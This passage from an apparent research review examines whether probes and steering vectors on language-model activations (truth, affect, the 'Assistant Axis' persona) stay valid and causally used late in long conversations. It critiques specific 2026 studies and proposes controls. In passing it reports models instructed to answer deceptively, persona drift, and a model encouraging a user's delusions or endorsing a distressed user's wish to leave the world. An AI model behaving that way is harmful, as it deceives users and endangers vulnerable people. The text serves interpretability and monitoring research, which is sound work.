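*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, a distance, and which open bracket had to be closed next. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, while blocking attention to the bracket that had to be closed next ruined it. The interventions were of different kinds, so the sizes of their effects are not strictly comparable, but the first result shows that a model can carry decodable information it does not need.

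Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a less absolute version of this in a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively. They then split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of its learned directions. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

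They then subtracted sets of features from the activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is how active feature *i* is and *d*ᵢ is its direction. Removing features from both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were much closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The features specific to the probe evidently had some influence on the answers, though less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

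It is better evidence if the model itself can use the information. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), researchers took activations from a model's written reasoning on maths problems and inserted them into another run. For almost every problem, at least one insertion produced the correct answer, even where the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one. Random vectors of the same length preserved only 20.7% of the successes. The scoring was generous, since a problem counted as solved if any one of many insertions worked, but later layers could evidently use what the activations contained. This does not establish whether they had used it in the original run.

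For the outdated preferences, a researcher could remove the information about the current value and compare the effect on correct and incorrect answers. A newly fitted probe should confirm that the information is gone, and removing the same number of random directions should do little harm. If the model normally uses this information, its correct answers should become wrong while its outdated ones mostly stay the same. If the correct answers stay correct, the model does not rely on the information the probe found, so finding it when the model answers incorrectly does not show that the model failed to use it.

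A second task could provide similar evidence in the feelings conversation. After the model answers "Yes" at turn 40, the researcher might ask it to sort a list of things, including a person, a thermostat and the model itself, by whether they have feelings. If the model puts itself with the thermostat, the old verdict still affects some of its behaviour. But the new task might have made the model drop a role in which it was expected to say "Yes", so the researcher should ask the original question again afterwards.

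## Interventions at late positions

Suppose that, in activations just before the model answers, a researcher finds a direction that separates questions whose true answer is "Yes" from those whose true answer is "No". At turn 1 of the feelings conversation, adding this direction to the activation makes the model more likely to answer "Yes". At turn 40, the same addition might have the same effect, no effect or the opposite effect. A probe at that position would give the same score in all three cases, so the researcher has to change the activation at both turns and compare the answers.

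### Steering, removal and patching

In each case the researcher replays the conversation unaltered, adds the test question, and changes activations only in that last turn. Otherwise the model would also be responding to changes in its earlier replies.

For an activation *h* and a direction *d*, Guo and colleagues write steering as

*h*′ = *h* + α ‖*h*‖ *d*/‖*d*‖

so that α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's own length. The direction, layer, token and α should be the same at turn 1 and turn 40. If activations are longer at turn 40, the same α adds a longer vector, so it is worth repeating the test with a fixed length. The researcher tries several strengths, including 0, which should reproduce the original answer, and repeats each with random directions of equal length. These show how far any disturbance of that size would move the answer. It is best to record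 the log-odds of "Yes" and not only the answer.

To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

where *ŵ* is the direction scaled to length 1. If activations normally lie far from zero along *ŵ*, this also shifts all of them, which the researcher can avoid by setting the component to its average for that turn. A newly fitted probe then shows how much of the information is left.

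Patching requires two runs that end in the same question, so that their tokens line up. The turn 1 run can supply the activations to patch in at turn 40, but a run with forty turns about gardening is a closer match because it is the same length.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works equally well at both turns, and random directions do little | Later layers still respond to the direction as before | Whether the model's own variation along it is large enough to matter |
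| Steering has little effect at turn 40 | Later layers respond less to this direction | Whether the truth axis has turned, or the answer was too certain to move |
| Steering has the opposite effect at turn 40 | The response to this direction has reversed | Whether the direction has a new meaning, or the role calls for false answers |
| Removal changes the answer at turn 1 but not at turn 40 | The answer depends less on this direction | Whether later layers rebuild the information |
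| Activations from turn 1 restore "No" at turn 40 | The difference between the activations is enough to change the answer | Which part of the difference matters |

The researcher should steer with both the old probe's direction and the refitted probe's. If the old direction no longer works but the refitted one does, the truth axis has probably rotated and the model still uses it. If neither works but the refitted probe still classifies "No" as true, the model may have stopped using the information, as in a purely behavioural change. If the refitted probe now classifies "Yes" as true and steering works as it did at turn 1, the new answer most likely comes from a changed representation.

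### A steering effect that reversed in one of two conversations

Lampinen and colleagues compared steering early and late in the two conversations where the factuality margins had reversed. They fitted a new direction at the token before the model's answer to predict whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". The training data were again generic factual questions, asked in an empty context and in an opposite-day context. They then steered Gemma along this direction while it answered questions about consciousness or chakras.

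In an empty context, the vector pushed the answers towards "Yes" on both topics. After the conversation about chakras, it pushed them towards "No", but after the one about consciousness, it still pushed them towards "Yes".

Gemma was answering every chakra question wrong on a balanced set, so it was saying "Yes" to half of them and its answers could shift in either direction. The reversal therefore doesn't come from answers that were already all "Yes".

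If the conversation only made the model represent false claims about chakras as true, that would not by itself explain the reversal. Suppose that later layers turn the activation's position along the direction, *t*, into an answer with log-odds *kt* for "Yes". The conversation would then have changed *t* for those questions, but *k* would still be positive, and adding to *t* would still favour "Yes". A negative *k* would mean that later layers turn "true" into "No", as they would have to in Jayabahu's game when the model deceives a rival. Gemma's wrong answers about chakras are compatible with either a changed *t* or a negative *k*.

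This is a simplified account, and the experiment lacks two comparisons that would test it. Lampinen and colleagues don't describe steering with random directions, so strong steering in any direction might have favoured "No" after that conversation. They also steered only on questions about each topic. Gemma still answered generic questions well after the chakras conversation, so if the vector reversed its effect on those too, the cause would be broader than a change in how the model treats chakras.

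The experiment can't establish whether the direction in the main experiments affects the answers, because it steered along a different one. The direction in the main experiments was also read at the supplied answer, where changing the activation could affect only what the model writes next. A direct test would supply "No", steer along that direction at that word, and check whether the model goes on to defend the answer or retract it. In the consciousness result, the factuality margin reversed but the steering effect did not, which is another reason not to treat the two directions as one.

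### Repairing outdated answers

Guo and colleagues used patching to find out why models give outdated values when the current one is still decodable. They took 120 prompts in which their Qwen model had returned an old value of a variable. For each they built a matching prompt that the model answered correctly, by renaming the variable in the earlier lines. The same values then stood in the same places but no longer competed. They copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured

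*R* = 100 × (*g*ᵣ − *g*ᶠ) / (*g*ˢ − *g*ᶠ)

where *g* is the score of the current value minus that of the old one, in the run with the replacement (*g*ᵣ), the failed run (*g*ᶠ) and the successful run (*g*ˢ). If the gap is −2 in the failed run, 3 in the successful one and 2 after the replacement, *R* is 80%. A negative *R* means that the replacement favoured the old value even more.

| Component copied from the successful run | Average recovery |
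|---|---|
| Activations in late layers | 78.1% |
| Activations in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Keys of all assignments | 11.1% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Query at the end of the prompt | 11.2% |

"Late" here refers to layers within one pass through the model, not to later turns. The 78.1% is the least surprising figure, because the successful run's answer is already largely fixed at the late layers, and copying the activations there copies the answer.

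In attention, the model compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and takes in more information from positions whose keys match more closely. Replacing the keys of the old assignments closed about half the gap, so competition from those lines evidently causes much of the error. But the new keys came from lines with a different variable name and should match the query less well by design, so the result doesn't show why the current assignment loses to the old ones.

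One of their experiments does compare the same repair with and without further turns before the question. In the much smaller Pythia model, they replaced the key at the user's update with its counterpart from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first. Replacing the query instead corrected 77% and 6%, respectively. Control patches that changed nothing corrected no failures, so asking the question earlier was not enough to correct them.

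A repair that works right after a change in the conversation may therefore explain little about the answer many turns later. In the feelings example, a researcher who patches turn 5 should still measure the answer at turn 40. The remaining turns in the Pythia test mentioned the old value again, and it isn't clear whether this mention or the extra text undid the repair. Repeating the test without the mention would help, as would testing a larger model.

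Results from the same model show why a single random control isn't enough. Removing the attention heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of errors on new examples, while removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average. But across 64 random sets, 95% of the results fell between 0.8% and 29.9%, so a comparison with only one set could have hidden most of the effect.

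### When steering writes the answer

Guo and colleagues also steered the activation at the position where the answer begins, in Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each failure, they added a direction equal to the probe's weights for the current value minus its weights for the competing one, and compared the effect with that of a random direction of equal length. At the final layer, with α at 0.4, targeted steering reduced the share of failures that kept their original kind of error by 39.5 percentage points more than random steering in Qwen, and by 69.5 points more in Llama. Near the middle layer, the differences were −1.1 points in Qwen and 1.8 points in Llama.

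The final-layer effect is hard to interpret because the model is about to turn that activation into words. It scores each possible word by comparing the activation with a fixed vector for that word. Leaving out a normalising step, steering changes the score of the current value relative to the old one by

α ‖*h*‖ (*u*ᶜ − *u*ᵒ) · *d*/‖*d*‖

where *u*ᶜ and *u*ᵒ are the two words' vectors. If *d* overlaps with their difference, steering writes the current value into the output almost directly. Random directions rarely overlap with it, so they can't rule this out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention used the known answer and could favour it directly. It shows that the output can still change at the last moment, but it is little evidence that the model had failed to use the probe's information.

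To help separate the two possibilities, the researcher could present the answers as lettered options after turn 40 and swap the letters between trials. A vector that marks what the question asks as true should favour whichever letter stands for "Yes", while one that only promotes the word "Yes" should have little effect. If the effect also survives when the researcher steers several layers before the output, the vector is less likely to be promoting the word directly.

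Guo and colleagues also used a method that doesn't write the value. At the end of the prompt, they raised the attention scores of tokens that stated the current value by β and lowered those of the old values by β. This multiplies the current value's attention relative to the old ones by *e*²ᵝ, but the model still has to copy the value from the text. With β adjusted for each prompt, accuracy rose by 45 to 79 percentage points in five models, and the models kept at least 98% of their originally correct answers. Making the change at random heads or positions had much less effect, and reversing its direction lowered accuracy. This is better evidence that the models could use the current value. With a fixed β, however, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved only from 40.5% to 41.7%.

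Redirecting attention requires knowing where the right answer appears in the text. This works for a user's new address but not for the feelings question, because the original "No" comes from training and may not appear in the conversation.

### Removing a direction that a probe can read

Removing a direction can show that the model hardly needs it, even though a probe can read it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) studied passages that models have memorized, such as the opening of a common software licence. They trained a probe to tell memorized passages from paraphrases in the same style and tested it on a passage it had not seen. To allow for ordinary differences in wording, they subtracted a second probe's accuracy at telling two sets of paraphrases apart. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the gap was 0.643 after the fourth layer.

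They then removed the probe's direction at that point. The gap fell to 0.161, but the model kept reciting the passages. Across seven passages, the average log-probability of a token fell by 0.053 to 0.116 nats (units of natural logarithm). A fall of 0.116 nats lowers a token's probability by about 11%.

Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction the probe reads is separable from whatever produces the recitation. That seems mostly right, but the direction may still have contributed a little, because the loss from removing it was two to nearly five times as large on the memorized passages as on other text, where it was only 0.025 nats per token. Later layers also rebuilt part of the signal, and the gap had partly recovered by the sixth and last layer. Recitation may therefore have survived because it didn't depend on the direction, or because later layers could reconstruct it. Removing the direction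 again at every later layer would help distinguish these explanations.

A result like this also needs a positive control, meaning an intervention of similar size at the same place that does change the behaviour. Without one, the researcher can't tell whether the direction is unimportant or the whole layer has little influence on the output. For the feelings question, turn 1 could provide the control. If removing the truth direction changes the answer there but not at turn 40, the method can at least detect an effect.

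The check with a new probe can also mislead. Rupa and Andy trained models to suppress the direction, and at the last layer of one such model, a newly fitted probe put every held-out passage on the wrong side. This 0% accuracy is a complete reversal, but it could be mistaken for complete removal.

### Steering through whole conversations

Developers who steer a chatbot usually do so at every token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues tested whether this still works after 20 turns in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). They steered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model towards five concepts, such as islands or mathematical operations, in 30 conversations per method. Another language model rated whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The percentages compare the first three turns with the last three.

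| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Shifting and rescaling each coordinate | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Difference of class averages | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Leading direction of variation | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
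| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The first method, which the researchers developed themselves, removes from the steering vector the directions along which other concepts vary more than the target concept does.

When the intervention used the difference of class averages, the replies expressed the concept about as often at the end of the dialogue as at the start, but their fluency collapsed and they became repetitive. A researcher who looked only at the combined score could easily and wrongly conclude that the vector had lost its effect on the concept.

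Xenos and colleagues kept the steered tokens in the model's memory, so each reply built on earlier steered replies. Errors could accumulate even if the model responded to the vector exactly as it had at turn 1. The test is realistic for a deployed chatbot, but it can't separate accumulated damage from a changed response to the vector. Replaying an unsteered conversation and steering only the last reply would separate the two.

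*DIAL* (2026) reports that the effect itself weakened over ten turns. A small added network takes a description of the concept and computes a new change for every token of a Gemma 2 model's replies. The concept score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.55 at turn 1 to 1.13 at turn 2 and 0.69 at turn 10. Each turn contained a different request, so the researchers also asked each request alone. Over turns 2 to 10, the score averaged 0.65 lower in the conversation than alone, so harder requests do not explain the drop.

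But the added network had been trained only on single exchanges, so it may have computed less suitable changes in a longer context. When the researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half of its training requests, a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns. The original version had ended at 0.75. The model could therefore still be steered at turn 10, and much of the loss came from the steering method.

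A steering vector can be confounded in the same way as a probe. Xenos and colleagues estimated concept vectors from examples, about 90% of which came from one topic. With a simple average-based method, the vector pointed mostly towards that topic, and its score fell by 46%. A truth direction fitted only on examples where the true answer is also the expected one has the same weakness. If adding it changes the answer at turn 1 but not at turn 40, the model may have stopped responding to the expected-answer part while still responding to truth.

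### Activations outside their normal range

A common objection to all these methods is that they create activations the model would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this often happens across a wide range of methods. Whether it matters depends on how the later layers respond. An unusual activation may fall in a region they treat as normal, or it may cross a boundary and produce an output for reasons unrelated to the model's ordinary computation.

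Reporting steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length can hide how large the change is relative to the natural difference between true and false statements. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the averages for true and false statements are 6 apart along the probe's direction. Steering with α at 0.4 adds 40, almost seven times the natural difference. A random vector of length 40 is a useful control for general disturbance, but it doesn't test the effect of pushing an activation far past every true statement along the probe's direction. The researcher should therefore report strength in units of the natural difference and check whether an effect already appears at about one unit.

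Long conversations make this harder because the normal range can move. In the earlier example of a shift, true statements averaged 3 along the probe's direction at turn 1 and 0.5 at turn 40, with a standard deviation of 1. Copying a typical value of 3 from turn 1 into a statement at turn 40 would put it 2.5 standard deviations above the average true statement there. If the model then said "No", the extreme value might be the cause.

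One remedy is to copy the statement's position relative to the midpoint of the two classes. The midpoint was 0 at turn 1 and −2.5 at turn 40, so a value of 3 at turn 1 becomes 0.5 at turn 40, where true statements normally lie late in the conversation. The midpoints should come from statements unrelated to the conversation, for the same reason as in realignment.

### Patching only part of an activation

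Copying a whole activation from turn 1 to turn 40 also copies everything else it encodes. To test truth alone, a researcher might copy only the component along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write this as

*h*′ = *h*ᴮ + (*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ)*v*

where *v* has length 1, and *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ are the components along *v* in the run copied from and the run copied into. They show that such a patch can change the answer as intended even when the model doesn't normally use *v*.

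The problem arises when *v* is an equal mixture of two directions at right angles. Activations differ between the runs along the first direction, but this has no effect on later layers. The second direction could affect the output, but it is normally dormant because activations along it are the same in both runs. If the runs differ by 2 along the first direction, the patch moves the activation by 1 along each, and the change along the dormant direction changes the answer. It then looks as if the model had stored the answer along *v*, but the patch has created a route that the model was not using.

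Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2's MLP layers, the small networks that process each token separately. An MLP's hidden layer has more dimensions than its output, so many directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output. To test for this, they removed the part of *v* that can't affect the output and repeated the patch with the rest. If most of the patch's effect disappeared, they treated the original result as an illusion.

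Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. They argue that natural activations usually vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good description of what the network does can fail the test. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In one of the two tasks, patches inside these small networks produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 was right 91.6% of the time.

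Wu and colleagues' main example is a network with three hidden units that carry *x*, 0 and *x*, and have output weights of 0, 2 and 1. The output is *x*, and it comes entirely from the third unit. Yet when they apply the test to the third unit's direction, only 20% of the patch's effect remains, so the test would wrongly reject that unit.

This result depends on how they scale the vector. After removing the part that can't affect the output, they left the remainder shorter than 1, although the patching formula requires length 1. They expected that restoring the length would make the loss of effect larger, but the third unit then keeps 100% of its effect. So does a mixture of the first two units, which works only by activating the dormant second one. The test can't separate the sound direction from the suspect one in this network because there is only one output, and the part of any direction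 that can affect it always points the same way. A language model's layers have hundreds or thousands of outputs, so the example shows little about how well the test works in such a model.

Makelov and colleagues argue that patches are less prone to the problem in the residual stream, which truth probes usually read. A researcher can still check for it by also copying the whole activation. If copying only the truth component from turn 1 restores "No" but copying the whole activation doesn't, the partial patch may have worked through a dormant route. Alternatively, the activation may contain two real signals whose effects normally cancel, and the partial patch may have separated them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it is unlikely to be common.

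## Two cases of falling scores put through the tests

The tests described so far are most useful when a researcher reads their results together. The table combines the results for the feelings question at turn 40, with both answers supplied. Generic items are statements about things that haven't come up in the conversation. Late steering means steering along a truth direction late in the conversation, and the table compares its effect with that of the same steering at turn 1.

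| Where "No" loses score | Fixed probe on generic items | Refitted probe on "No" | Late steering | Model's answer | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After neutral turns as well | Fails | True | Works along the refitted direction | "No" | Invalid readout, from length |
| Only after turns about feelings | Fails | True | Works along the refitted direction | "No" | Invalid readout, from content |
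| Only after turns about feelings | Works | False | Works as before | "Yes" | Representational change |
| Nowhere | Works | True | Weak or reversed | "Yes" | Behavioural change |
| Only after turns about feelings | Works | True | Weak or reversed | "Yes" | Mixed: behavioural change, and a probe that follows the expected answer |
| Partly after neutral turns, further after turns about feelings | Works less well | False | Works along the refitted direction | "Yes" | Mixed: invalid readout and representational change |
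| Only after turns about feelings | Works | Not fitted | Not tried | "Yes" | Ambiguous: representational change, or a probe that follows the expected answer |

The case for representational change holds only if the refitted probe's training data include some examples where truth and the expected answer conflict. The result is also ambiguous if a test has not been run. Lampinen and colleagues did not refit their probe, so either reading in the last row could explain the reversals they found.

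Two other studies from 2026 tracked falling scores over more ordinary conversations. Neither was designed to separate the three explanations, and each included only some of the tests.

| Test | Martorell and Bianchi | *The Assistant Axis* |
|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | None | Coding conversations with the same limit on turns, not matched in tokens |
| Fixed direction checked late | Yes, on replies written to order | No |
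| Refitted direction | No | No |
| Late intervention | Steering at every turn, with one pooled result | Capping throughout a few replayed conversations |
| Same reply scored at different turns | No | No |
| Output compared with the score | The model's rating of its own state | Harmful replies |

### Affect scores over ten turns

Martorell and Bianchi studied eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, using the same 100 topics for every model. Sixty were everyday topics, such as sourdough baking, and the other forty were meant to bring out a particular state, such as sadness after a rejected application.

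To build a probe for wellbeing, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be profoundly happy and the other profoundly sad. They took the difference between the average activations under the two prompts and divided each coordinate by its variance, so that a few highly variable coordinates would not dominate. The probes for interest, focus and impulsivity came from similar pairs of prompts. The table gives the median separation across the eight models and averages for the other measures.

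| Concept | Self-rating, turn 1 to 10 (0–9 scale) | Probe score, turn 1 to 10 (SD) | Probe score, turn 2 to 10 (SD) | Separation of instructed replies, turns 2–10 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 | −0.63 | −0.17 | 3.1 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | −0.33 | 2.1 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | −0.04, not significant | 6.7 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | +0.14 | 1.9 |

Although the averages fell, Qwen's interest and focus scores rose by about half a standard deviation, so the fall is not a general property of ten-turn conversations.

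The last column comes from a check that the probes still worked late in the dialogue. At 100 points in each model's conversations, Martorell and Bianchi told the model to respond, for example, in the happiest or the saddest way possible. They then deleted the instruction and scored the new reply in the context of the conversation. On turns 2 to 10, the happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive reply scored higher in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31, so the probes were clearly still responding to affect.

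Two of the probes had become less sensitive, though. Averaged over the models, the separation for interest fell from 3.2 standard deviations at turn 1 to 2.4 afterwards, and for impulsivity from 2.5 to 1.9. Reduced sensitivity could lower a score even if the model's state stayed the same. Suppose the midpoint between the bored and the interested replies does not move. The interested replies then go from 1.6 standard deviations above it to 1.2. An ordinary reply that started at the same level would lose 0.4, and one that started half as far above the midpoint would lose 0.2. This might explain part of the fall in interest, but it doesn't explain the wellbeing or focus scores, for which the paper reports no loss of sensitivity.

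The check also cannot detect a shift that lowers both scores equally, because it compares two replies at the same point in a conversation. The table reports falls in average score, which such a shift would produce.

In their experiment with added questions, the request for a self-rating and the neutral question about reply length each displaced the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The neutral question lowered the wellbeing score by 2.85 on average and the interest score by 5.23, nearly as much as the questions about those states did. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking a question changes the model's affective state. I find that hard to accept for a question about length. Both kinds of question required a single-digit answer, so the probes may well have responded to the format. The spread of the scores also shrank to about a fifth of its usual size, as we might expect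 if the model was preparing a similar answer every time.

If the type of message can shift a score this much, it could also explain a fall of half a standard deviation. The first user message opens a topic, while later ones follow up on a reply. Most of the fall in wellbeing and focus came between turns 1 and 2, when that difference first appears. The sizes of the shift and the falls are not directly comparable, because the question experiment read a single token, while the falls were measured using averages over whole replies.

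The wording of the replies may have changed too. The first reply might be warm and encouraging and the tenth more matter-of-fact, and the score would change even if the probe measured only tone. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure expressed affect. Scoring the same fixed reply at several turns would remove the difference in wording. An easy first check would be to track the score that Martorell and Bianchi also recorded at the opening token of each reply, before the model had written any of it.

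### What the steering adds

The steering results suggest that the probes were not wrong, even though the ratings rose while three of the scores fell. Adding a probe's direction during the conversation and the question moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations and the opposite way in two. Going from the negative to the positive setting changed the rating by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and 0.9 to 1.0 points for the other concepts. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi also steered along 20 random directions. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases, so some of its effect may come from disturbing the model in general.

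In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, steering only the model's last reply shifted the probe score over that reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but changed the later rating by at most 0.05 points. Steering from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the full effect, so the rating depended mostly on activations from that point on. Focus was a partial exception, because steering the whole conversation before the question had 29% of the full effect on its rating. A rating could therefore rise while the state during the replies fell, which makes it little help in deciding whether that state had changed.

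They steered at all ten turns but pooled the results, so we don't know whether the same vector had less effect at turn 10 than at turn 1. Breaking the results down by turn would supply the missing late-intervention result without new experiments.

The falls in wellbeing and focus still have three possible explanations: a change in the affect the model represents, a change in the tone of its replies, or a general shift in the scores once the conversation is under way. The probes did not fail completely, and a steady effect of length is unlikely because so little of the fall came after turn 2. Interest is the score most likely to reflect a continuing change, because it fell by 0.33 after turn 2, but its probe had also become less sensitive.

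### Projections on the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* measures how far a chatbot has moved from its usual persona, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, with five system prompts per role. Another model judged whether the replies were in character. The paper averages the activations over the replies for each role and does the same for replies by the ordinary assistant. The axis is the assistant's average minus the average of the roles that the model fully played. It closely resembles the direction along which the roles differ most, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer.

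They then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per subject. The projection stayed in the assistant's range during coding and was mostly steady during writing tasks, although Gemma's drifted somewhat. It fell in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, in all three models and with all three simulated users.

The coding conversations are a rough matched baseline. They show that a long exchange with a simulated user is not enough to lower the projection. Their token counts don't match those of the other conversations, but length could explain the results only if it affected the projection very differently in therapy than in coding.

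The averages could also fall because different conversations contribute to them at different turns. The researchers averaged over every conversation that reached a given turn and kept any turn with at least ten conversations. Suppose the projection stays at 10 in half the conversations and at 4 in the rest. If only the conversations at 4 reach turn 15, the average drops from 7 to 4 even though no conversation's projection has changed. Individual transcripts in the paper do show the projection falling within a conversation, so this can't be the whole explanation. Following only the conversations that reached the last turn would show how much of the fall it explains.

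### The latest message and the history before it

To find out what moves the projection, the researchers also turned each user message into a vector that summarizes its meaning and used it to predict the projection of the reply. The vector explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply. They conclude that the projection depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous value.

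The 10% has little bearing on this. Suppose the latest message fully determined the projection, and the projections of neighbouring replies had a correlation of *r*. The change would depend equally on the latest message and the one before it, so the projection predicted from the latest message would explain only

(1 − *r*)/2

of its variance. With *r* at 0.8, that is 10%. The larger percentages are hard to interpret too. A message from a therapy conversation usually sounds like one, so its summary may partly reveal the subject of the conversation, and with it the kind of history that came before. To separate the two, a researcher could send the same final message after a therapy conversation and after a coding one.

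One transcript supports the researchers' reading. Qwen began by playing an information broker involved in insider trading, and its projection was low. After several requests for practical explanations, the projection returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

### Persona or prose style

The projection, like the affect scores, is an average over the model's own reply, so it may partly measure writing style. The user messages that lowered it included requests for a particular literary voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, but a model that writes this way on request is still doing an assistant's job. The axis probably captures a difference in prose style, because the roles used to build it included bards and ghosts.

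Experiments with base models, which have had no assistant training, suggest that the axis measures more than warm or emotional language. Steering these models towards the assistant end made their completions of "My job is to" describe therapists and consultants more often. Emotional support therefore lies partly on the assistant side of the axis, so a therapeutic tone alone might not explain the low projections in therapy conversations.

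No check late in the dialogue shows that the axis still separated the assistant from other characters by turn 15. The researchers could test this with the method from the affect study. They would regenerate a late reply twice, once under an instruction to answer as the ordinary assistant and once as a bard, then delete the instructions and compare the projections. If both projections had dropped by the same amount, the researchers would need a new offset. If the gap between them had narrowed, the researchers could fit a new axis to the late replies.

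### What steering and capping show

In single exchanges, steering away from the assistant made the models take on other identities more readily. Steering towards it reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a malicious persona. These tests show that the axis affects behaviour in single exchanges, but not whether it does so late in a conversation.

For longer conversations the researchers used capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls below a set level τ:

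*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds 3 along the axis. If the projection is 6, the activation does not change. They applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On the malicious-persona prompts, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering average performance on four tests of ability.

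They also replayed several conversations that had gone badly, using the same user messages but capping at every token. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, and with capping it responded more cautiously. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, and with capping it recognized the distress.

This is better evidence than the affect study that the measured direction matters in a long conversation. But capping began at the first turn, so the final reply may have improved because of the capped replies before it. Capping only the last reply would isolate the effect late in the conversation. The cap was also fairly strict, at about the average projection of ordinary assistant replies, so it probably raised many normal activations as well as unusually low ones. Capping random directions by a similar amount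 would be a useful control.

An invalid readout alone is unlikely to explain the falling scores in the replayed conversations, because the replies also changed and intervening on the axis changed them back. The projection may still have changed with the prose while something else caused the harmful replies. Ding and colleagues found a related limit in coding sessions, where steering along the one axis they tested did not restore the models' usual assistant style. For the average curves in therapy and philosophy, it is still unclear whether the persona or the style of the text changed.

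### Conversations and topics as the unit

Both studies measured many replies from far fewer conversations. Suppose *m* replies from one conversation all have a correlation of ρ with one another. The variance of an average over many such conversations is then

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent replies. In the affect study, the scores at the openings of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. If that held for every pair of turns, the factor for ten turns would be 5.5, and 1,000 replies would carry about as much information as 182 independent ones.

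The same dependence makes a change within a conversation easier to measure, because whatever raises the score at both turns cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If scores at turns 1 and 10 have a correlation of 0.5 and each has a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.41 if the turns were independent. Over 100 conversations, this gives a 95% interval of about ±0.2, the width Martorell and Bianchi report for single models. Treating replies as independent can therefore make an interval too narrow or too wide, depending on what is being measured.

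The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations with replacement, keeping all their turns, and repeats the analysis on each sample. When several models discuss the same topics, the researcher should resample topics and keep every model's conversation on each one. Martorell and Bianchi did this for the displacement by questions, among other results, but they estimated the falls with a regression. It lets a topic shift all the scores up or down, but not change how fast they fall across all the models. If some topics make scores fall faster in all eight models, the intervals for the average falls are too narrow. In the worst case they would be about ±0.2 instead of ±0.08. The falls from turn 1 would still differ from zero, but the 0.17 fall in wellbeing after turn 2 might not.

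*The Assistant Axis* has fewer than 100 independent units per subject, because its 100 conversations on each subject use only five user characters, each given 20 topics. One unusually intense character in the therapy conversations would affect a fifth of that data. A cautious analysis would also resample the characters, though five is too few for a reliable interval.

In their comparison of 23 models, Ding and colleagues resampled 12 positions in one coding session, so their intervals describe only how much the result might vary at other points in that session. To estimate variation between sessions, they resampled whole sessions from their larger collection of 57.

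### A limit for "no change"

The change in focus after turn 2 was not significant, but focus may still have been changing, because a small study can easily miss a real fall. To claim that a score stayed the same, a researcher has to decide beforehand how small a change counts as none and show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit.

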